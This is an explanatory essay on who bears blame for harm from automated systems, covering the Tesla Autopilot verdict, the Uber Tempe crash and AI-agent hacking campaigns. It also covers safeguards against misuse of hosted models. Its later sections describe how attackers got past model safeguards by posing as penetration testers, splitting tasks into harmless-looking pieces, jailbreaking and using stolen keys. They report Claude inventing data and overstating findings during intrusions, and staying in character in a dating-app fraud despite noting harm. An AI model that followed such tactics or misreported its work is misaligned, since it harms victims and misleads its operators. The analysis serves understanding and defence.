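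Smith's argument also helps the plaintiffs, because those uneventful trips had made McGee comfortable. The argument about the accelerator is better, but it applies mainly to braking, because an alarm would not have had to override McGee's use of the pedal. Tesla's manual listed the collision-warning system's range as up to 525 feet, and an alarm at that distance would have given him nearly six seconds to look up.

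Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a car built to brake for obstacles outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and the car behind might then hit it. They add that none of the three missing features was standard in 2019. But since 2017 General Motors had sold a system called Super Cruise, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. So at least two of the features were practical, even if most carmakers had not adopted them.

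The plaintiffs' hardest task was to show that a different design would have changed the outcome. People drop phones in every kind of car, and drivers without Autopilot have also run that stop sign. Cummings conceded that McGee might have been distracted anyway, but she thought the suspensions for inattentive drivers that Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day. Without Autopilot, he could still have sped and reached for his phone, but he would have had less reason to think the car would handle the driving.

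### The verdict and the appeal

Eight jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. They found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| | Amount the jury set | Tesla's part | McGee's part |
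|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million | none |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million | $86.43 million |

Punitive damages make up 82% of the $243 million awarded against Tesla, so the total is a poor measure of how the jury divided responsibility for the crash. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that McGee will not pay the share the jury assigned to him, because he had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant. Tesla does not have to cover that share either, because Florida generally holds each party liable only for its own. Some other states can require one defendant to pay everyone's share.

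In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In July the attorneys general of those three states sided with Tesla, asking the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

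The punitive award looks easier to attack than the finding of fault. Tesla can point out that Florida allows punitive damages only for something like a reckless disregard for human life, and that in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla describes as essentially the same evidence. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation makes a weaker argument, that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That does not follow, because two parties can both behave terribly even if one behaves worse.

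Tesla also complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers inflamed the jury with accusations about missing crash data. But in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations because it had told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. An independent researcher had then recovered it.

The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The verdict stands unless the court sets it aside.

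### Comparative fault

The jury could hold both McGee and Tesla responsible under a rule called comparative fault. Jurors decide whose wrongdoing contributed to an injury and assign each party a percentage of the fault, totaling 100%. They have no formula for this, so another jury might have given Tesla 10% or 50% on the same evidence.

McGee was the human director, since he chose the destination, switched on Autopilot and set the speed. Tesla argued that because he was in charge, only he should answer for the crash. The jury evidently accepted that he was in charge, and gave him the larger share of the blame. But it also found Tesla at fault for deciding, months or years earlier, where Autopilot would work and how closely it would check on drivers. McGee made neither of those decisions, even though he was in charge of the car.

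The jury found Tesla 33% responsible because of choices that people at the company made, so the verdict does not make the software responsible. It fits the claim that humans answer for what their tools do, and counts only against the further claim that the responsible human must be the user. The jury also applied one state's law, and its verdict does not settle how much moral blame anyone at Tesla deserves.

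A user's fault matters much more when the user is also the victim. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued, being 67% at fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), because those states bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. Tesla would then have paid nothing for the same design. Florida does not reduce damages for the victim's fault when the wrong was intentional, such as fraud, as a judge noted in a tobacco case in the US District Court's *Order Denying Motion for New Trial* (2019).

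### The Uber crash and the safety driver

The Arizona case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example ended very differently for the person behind the wheel. In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a dark road.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Besides turning off the emergency brake, Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed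 Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators, as a contributing factor.

In 2019 a county attorney announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family.

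The settlement meant that no jury divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber. A criminal court could not have done so, because it convicts or acquits each defendant separately and needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Such proof is easier to get against one woman on video than against a company whose engineers and managers each made part of the decision. The lack of charges against Uber is therefore poor evidence that it was less to blame than Tesla. If anything, Uber had more control than Tesla, since it employed the driver, wrote the software and chose to send her out alone.

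### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A company might shift the blame deliberately, but this can also happen because investigators and reporters look first at whoever was nearest the controls.

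One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed pilot error, but Elish argued that automation had taken away the practice the pilots needed and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

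The crumple zone metaphor fits Vasquez only in part. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, so Vasquez did have control when it mattered. McGee had even more control, since his foot was on the accelerator and he had a clear view for 11 seconds. Some drivers override the automation altogether. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that, in a later crash in Texas, a Tesla driver floored the accelerator and drove into a family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman. It would be a mistake to call that driver a crumple zone unless the car's design had led to the error.

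The best excuse Vasquez and McGee have is that few people could have stayed attentive for long in their position. Experiments can test whether this is true.

### How well people supervise automation

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention during long watches since the Second World War, when radar operators missed faint signals on their screens. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. He reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

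Reliable automation makes the problem worse, at least for people with other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. This suggests that people can supervise a machine for a while if they do nothing else. It is less reassuring about drivers who must supervise a car for an hour with a phone within reach.

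An experiment published in 2018 by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo comes closest to McGee's situation. Drivers spent about 30 minutes on a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told them to supervise it, and the car reminded them when their attention wandered. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did nothing. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) expected the car to deal with the obstacle and crashed into it, even though they were looking straight at it.

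The evidence from public roads comes mostly from drives that went wrong. In an investigation it closed in 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, had enough data to classify 467 Autopilot crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. These figures show that McGee's type of failure was common, but they don't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because nobody counted the inattentive drives that ended safely. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers' confidence but did too little to keep them attentive.

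### The duty a driver accepts

One objection to all these excuses is that McGee knew he had to supervise the car. Tesla told him so each time he switched on Autosteer, and he used it anyway because he wanted the help. Pilots, lifeguards and night nurses also do dull work in which emergencies are rare, and people still blame them if they aren't paying attention when one happens. If people who accepted a duty to supervise were excused once it became boring, nobody could rely on human supervision.

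This objection justifies McGee's 67% share of the blame. The experiments show how attention lapses in people who are trying to follow instructions, which is a good excuse for reacting a second late but a poor one for reaching to the floor at 62 miles per hour. McGee's 23 strikeouts also gave him better reason than most drivers to know that he did not supervise the car well. Like Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy, he knew about the risk before setting out.

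But Tesla had the same 23 strikeouts on record, so it could foresee the next lapse as well as he could. A company can't reasonably treat a driver's promise to pay attention as a safeguard when its own data show that he keeps breaking it. Business groups warn that holding carmakers liable on such grounds will discourage them from offering safety features. Lawyers who represent injured people answered that it encourages better ones, as Curley reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). A carmaker afraid of verdicts like this one might drop driver assistance, or it might keep the feature and lock out a driver after the fifth strikeout.

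McGee's acceptance of the duty also could not take away Benavides Leon and Angulo's claim against him or Tesla. He had agreed to Tesla's terms and got an easier commute in return, but they had no part in that bargain.

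## Hackers who direct AI agents

Hackers who use AI agents to break into other people's computers intend harm, which should make them the easiest case for the tool view. George McGee didn't intend any, so the jury in Miami had to compare his carelessness with Tesla's. The hackers choose a victim, and the agent works out how to get in. In 2025 this was rare enough that a single campaign made news around the world, but by late 2026 it was common.

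### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

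The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Most of the tools were free programs that professional testers use.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work of carrying out the intrusions. People chose the targets and decided how far to go.

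| Stage | What people decided | What they left to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Which organisation to attack | Almost nothing |
| Finding a way in | Whether to move from looking to attacking | Mapping the network, finding weaknesses, writing and testing the attack |
| Moving through the network | Whether to use stolen passwords, and on which sensitive systems | Collecting passwords and working out what each one opened |
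| Taking data | What to take and keep | Searching databases and sorting the contents by their value as intelligence |
| Keeping records | Nothing | Writing up each step so that another operator could take over |

These decisions took people little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. By the time the operator chose what to take, Claude had already downloaded the results of its search and created a secret account for getting back in. The operator's approval therefore did little to restrain Claude, though Claude was doing what the operator had sent it to do.

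### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Claude's mistakes made the operation less effective. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. One of them, Dan Tentler, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else does. Anthropic's report leaves out technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same intruders in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and recommends using it to defend networks.

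The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of the requests, without explaining what counts as a unit of work. In its two timed examples, human work made up only about 4 or 5% of the total time, taking the middle of each range. Counting important decisions instead would give people a much larger share. The security company CrowdStrike accepted Anthropic's figure in *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, but called the attackers' techniques and tools "surprisingly conventional".

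These doubts matter for predicting what agents will soon be able to do, but much less for assigning blame. The operators picked the victims and wanted their data, and they would be just as guilty if Claude had done only half the work.

### Attacks in 2026

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four more campaigns, which ran from May to August. In all four, the attackers got past the safeguards of commercial AI models and let agents built on Claude Code choose their own next steps, according to the technology site kv.by. One attacker, who used Spanish and English, targeted at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. Another, probably a Chinese speaker, attacked government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States. A Russian-speaking group could start a seven-stage attack with a single command and stole data about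 the corporate clients of an American software company.

The remaining attacker, in Indonesia, had little technical skill. This person gave Claude Code 819 ready-made "skills" (packages of instructions), collected mostly from public websites, and sometimes had to urge the model to keep trying. With this approach, the attacker broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies. As with the fake shooting videos made with Runway, software had removed the effort that used to keep such people out. CrowdStrike concluded that engineering was no longer the main barrier to running many attacks at once (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). The limit now is how much use of a model attackers can get.

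CrowdStrike could study these four attackers closely because they had left their files open on the internet, as Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) explains. More careful attackers may work differently. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that agents were turning basic break-ins into a commodity, but it was almost certain that such attacks would become more common.

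Many attackers used ARTEX, a free framework made for testing a network's defences, which connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used it against more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A person chose the targets and goals, and gave the agents instructions in Chinese when they reached a decision point.

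Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker at a keyboard typically managed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The number of organisations the group broke into is less clear. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in, but the company told the news site CyberScoop that the group had got into about 140, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

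Some hackers divide the work with agents differently than GTG-1002 did. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which people broke in by hand, then waited two weeks before installing an agent. The agent took over the administrator accounts that controlled the network in three to four days.

All this takes a lot of computing. In a single Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. But attackers can steal access to a model or buy stolen access from underground shops, which charge between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. At those prices, the planning agents' reading would cost between $140 and $35,000.

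On 13 November, the FBI warned that the ARTEX framework let people with limited expertise automate several stages of an attack. It said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in less than three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. On 5 December, the FBI added that attackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement.

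CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Investigators had learned what to look for by then, so better detection may explain part of the increase. It probably does not explain all of it, because organisations in Britain reported more AI-assisted attacks to the government in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

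### A human director outside the loop

In mid-November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving beyond simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. One example was a framework called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. When the maker of a popular web application released a security update, the framework worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an attack on that flaw and launched it, without needing human approval at any stage. Help Net Security reported that Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate this work "without a human in the loop".

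About two weeks earlier, Rohit Nambiar, one of Google's own researchers, had said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Both statements can be true, because exploit_agent wrote and launched attacks with no human in the loop, but a person still directed it. That person installed it, connected it to several AI models and noted in Russian that the access keys were for "auto-exploitation". The list of victims suggests that this person was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

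People can be responsible for harm that happens while they are somewhere else. In the 1960s Edward and Bertha Briney, an Iowa couple, tied a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse they owned, so that it would fire when the door opened. The shot hit Marvin Katko in the leg when he broke in to look for old bottles and jars. The Brineys were not there and did not know who would open the door, but a jury ordered them to pay Katko $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971.

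An agent is much less predictable than a shotgun tied to a door. The operator of exploit_agent may not have known which site it would attack next or how, and Sparrow's argument for excusing a military commander starts from that kind of uncertainty. The argument doesn't excuse a hacker who tells an agent to break into whatever it can, because the hacker, unlike the commander, has no lawful purpose to weigh against the risk. If the agent wipes a hospital's records, the hacker can't plead that nobody expected it to choose a hospital. Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed the user most when the user had ordered the hacking.

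The tool view therefore gives the right answer about blame here, but these cases are weak evidence that AI is only a tool. If GTG-1002 had instead hired freelance security testers and told them the same story about testing a client's defences, the operators would still have been to blame for the theft, even though the testers were people with minds of their own. Criminal lawyers call a person deceived in this way an innocent agent, and they treat the deceiver as the one who committed the crime.

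### Blame when the culprit is out of reach

Blaming a hacker does little for victims if nobody can find him or bring him to court. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker used ARTEX to steal customer data from South Korean financial companies. The breaches affected 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups that might buy the data.

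This attacker carelessly left behind records of sessions with an AI model. CrowdStrike found them, and one contained a username and the name of a city in southern China. Few victims get such a good lead. But China does not extradite its own citizens, so the Korean customers depend on Chinese police to arrest anyone, and an arrest would not make their data private again.

Victims are less likely to see their hackers stand trial when a government is behind the attack. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and ten years later none of them had stood trial. Officials now suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. American agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers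 automate attacks on US targets*.

Victims can seldom sue a foreign state either. An American living in Maryland accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware and monitoring him for months. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed his case without deciding whether Ethiopia had done it. American law lets people sue foreign states for such a wrong only if all of it took place in the United States, and he alleged that part of it had happened abroad.

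This is a serious problem for the claim that rules should bind the users of AI and not its developers. Breaking into computers was a crime in most countries long before AI agents existed. A new law against hacking with AI would add little, since these hackers already break the existing laws. Punishment might still deter hackers who live where police can arrest them, such as the attacker in Indonesia who broke into Indonesian government sites, but it is unlikely to deter a spy whose own government ordered the attack.

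Other people are easier to reach, although they deserve less blame or none. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts and warned the organisations affected, but the group had already got into some of them. The developer of ARTEX withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it. Copies stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may not have belonged to criminals.

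The organisations that hold the data can do the most to protect it. A bank is a victim when someone steals its customers' records, but it also has a duty to those customers, who cannot secure its computers themselves. Requiring it to meet that duty does not excuse the thief.

### Whether ordinary defence is enough

Security agencies are fairly optimistic about ordinary defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Agents also leave many traces, which makes them easier to catch than a patient human intruder.

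The details of the attacks support the NCSC's view. To get into a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agent a 2022 file of digital keys, which had probably not changed since. Changing them would have taken very little effort. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of a real account. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change how fast and how widely hostile groups can pursue their aims, but not the aims themselves.

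But the advice works only if organisations follow it, and many have failed to for years. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complains of "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections. Organisations often avoided the consequences because attackers didn't have time to look for every weakness. Now an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Postponing security updates has also become more dangerous, because a framework like exploit_agent can use an update to work out how to attack everyone who has not installed it. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days.

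Defenders can use AI too, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release capable models. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence about GTG-1002. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Attackers may also depend less on known weaknesses in future. Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. That count does not show that AI found the flaws.

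A test by the British government's AI Security Institute gives more direct evidence. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The researchers gave the models a goal and no further help, and the models devised new techniques and built their own tools.

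The test was in some ways easier for the models than a real attack. A configuration error let them bypass the outer part of the network, and there were no security staff to respond to suspicious activity. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the danger to real networks depends partly on how well AI companies can keep attackers from using the same abilities.

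## Preventing misuse in models that a company hosts

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's computers, so the developer can inspect each request, refuse it and block the user who sent it. The amount of misuse this can prevent depends largely on what the developer can learn about users' intentions.

### One harmful request

Suppose a man wants to read his former girlfriend's messages. He asks a chatbot to write a program that secretly records everything typed on her laptop and sends it to him.

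The model will probably refuse. During training, developers reward a model for helping with ordinary requests and for declining harmful ones, and this man has made his purpose plain. But the model has only the text of the conversation, so it cannot check who owns a laptop, and some employers monitor their own laptops with similar programs.

If the model starts to answer anyway, a classifier may stop it. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden content. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two versions of its strongest publicly available model, to detect malware, among other things. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the service passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, instead of refusing them.

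In addition to model-level safeguards (trained refusals and classifiers), the company can examine the man's account as a whole. In the past week he may have asked how to guess a phone's passcode and how to tell when someone is out. Each question could be innocent, but together they suggest stalking. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that it had found through automated checks and human investigation.

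Identity checks usually come earlier, when someone opens an account or asks for access to a sensitive capability. They don't reveal what a person intends to do, so this man, who has a genuine passport and no reason to hide it, would pass.

If the company concludes that a user is stalking a woman, it can ban him and report him to the police. A banned user can open another account or go to a competitor, but the police can question him, examine his computer and warn the woman. Whether the law requires the company to report him is a separate question.

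| Safeguard | Model-level? | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | The text of the conversation |
| Classifiers | Yes | The text of the request and answer, and in some systems the model's internal activity |
| Account monitoring | No | Past requests, payment details, location and links to other accounts |
| Identity checks | No | A name and perhaps an employer, if the documents are genuine |
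| Bans | No | Whatever the company can use to recognise the same person again |
| Reports to authorities | No | Everything above, plus what investigators can find out offline |

Determined users can deceive a company at each of these stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacker who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The requests therefore seemed to come from the keys' owners. A Russian team building attack drones held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A user in China who wanted help with an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a US defence manufacturer.

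Monitoring also depends on keeping records, and some services promise their customers not to keep any. One platform for virologists used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

### Why a model cannot tell what a request is for

In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most of the effort to make models safe was going to the wrong place. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes an argument that can be set out in steps:

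1. Whether a piece of text is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. A person with bad intentions can keep that from the model.
3. The model therefore often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. Training it to refuse more requests will block innocent people and still let many malicious ones through.
5. So most of the protection against misuse has to come from outside the model.

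Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a fake website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful content is on the website and never reaches the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the email scanners and lists of bad addresses that have protected people for decades.

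They make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then presents them misleadingly. They cite social media research that found true but misleading posts increased reluctance to be vaccinated 50 times as much as false ones did.

None of this requires tricking the model into breaking its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers might eventually prevent such tricks, but that the model would still lack the context it needs to recognise misuse. The same problem arises in hacking, because a hospital's security team and an extortionist may both ask for a list of weaknesses in the hospital's network, and the same answer would help both. The GTG-1002 hackers relied on this when they told Claude that they were testing a client's defences.

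A user can also split a harmful project into harmless parts. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian operation that built tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the operation, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the job into small tasks and spread them over several sessions. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get round European export controls. He asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic found each request mundane by itself.

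The largest deception in the report was a network of more than 20 dating apps. A studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks of April 2026. The apps told customers that everyone on them was human and charged for messages. But the studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-playing game instructions, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

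The dating apps also show where the argument is weaker. In a few conversations, including some in which a customer disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. It had enough information to stop, so better training might have helped. Agents that work for hours also see far more evidence than a chatbot that writes one email. An agent that has collected a company's passwords and is sorting the company's secrets by their value to a spy has good reason to doubt that it is running a security test.

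Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated nonconsensual sexual images of adults the same way, then changed their minds because a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented. But they added that a developer can make its model refuse to produce any nude images, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

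This concession matters because a developer can prevent some misuse without knowing who is asking, as long as it is willing to turn innocent users away too. xAI had that option with Grok. How far a developer should go depends on how much harm the malicious users would do and how much the innocent ones would lose.

### Requests that are dangerous from almost anyone

The case for refusing nearly everyone is strongest for requests that could help someone make biological weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a single malicious user could cause a catastrophe. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thought that some protections belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

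Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed biology and were not persuaded, pointing out that information about pathogens is already online, that the hard part is the laboratory work, and that most questions about that work concern biology in general. This was a reasonable view of early 2024 models. In Anthropic's own tests, even its 2025 models fell well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for current models.

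Anthropic's researchers have tested how well classifiers can enforce refusals on such subjects. The main threat is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer a question it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every forbidden question, so an attacker who finds one can use it throughout a project.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on many examples of allowed and forbidden content, which a model generated from a written list of rules. In the paper's automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model that had only its trained refusals, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

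The second version works in two stages. Simple detectors called probes read the model's internal activity as it answers, which takes very little computation, and a larger classifier then examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of this system, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares how much computation the two versions need.

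| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of automated attempts succeeded, and outside testers found one universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing by people |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of real traffic refused |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

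The progress on cost is clear, but the refusal figures are harder to compare because the first is an increase over the model's usual rate, and that increase was not statistically significant. No attack got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight of the testers' questions, but some may still have got useful answers to a few. All the authors work at Anthropic.

A classifier can also do well in such a test and still miss dangerous work that its rules do not cover. Anthropic's misuse report describes two researchers, both connected to state research programmes, who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The classifiers did not block most of their requests, as intended, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons. The researchers' stated aims were largely medical, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, but the same methods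 could produce a painkiller or a poison.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both permit the benefits and prevent the harm when the request doesn't reveal the user's intent. It now thinks that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. For this kind of research, then, Anthropic, which has put great effort into classifiers, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the model lacks the necessary information.

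### When nearly all users are innocent

Another problem for classifiers is that malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones each day.

| | Malicious requests | Innocent requests |
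|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

More than 99% of the requests the classifier blocks are innocent, even though it looks excellent. If it wrongly flagged half as many, it would still block more than 50 innocent requests for every malicious one. The company could not sensibly ban or report people because of a single flag. It also could not easily have people check every flagged request, because at five minutes each, this would take about 105 people working eight hours every day.

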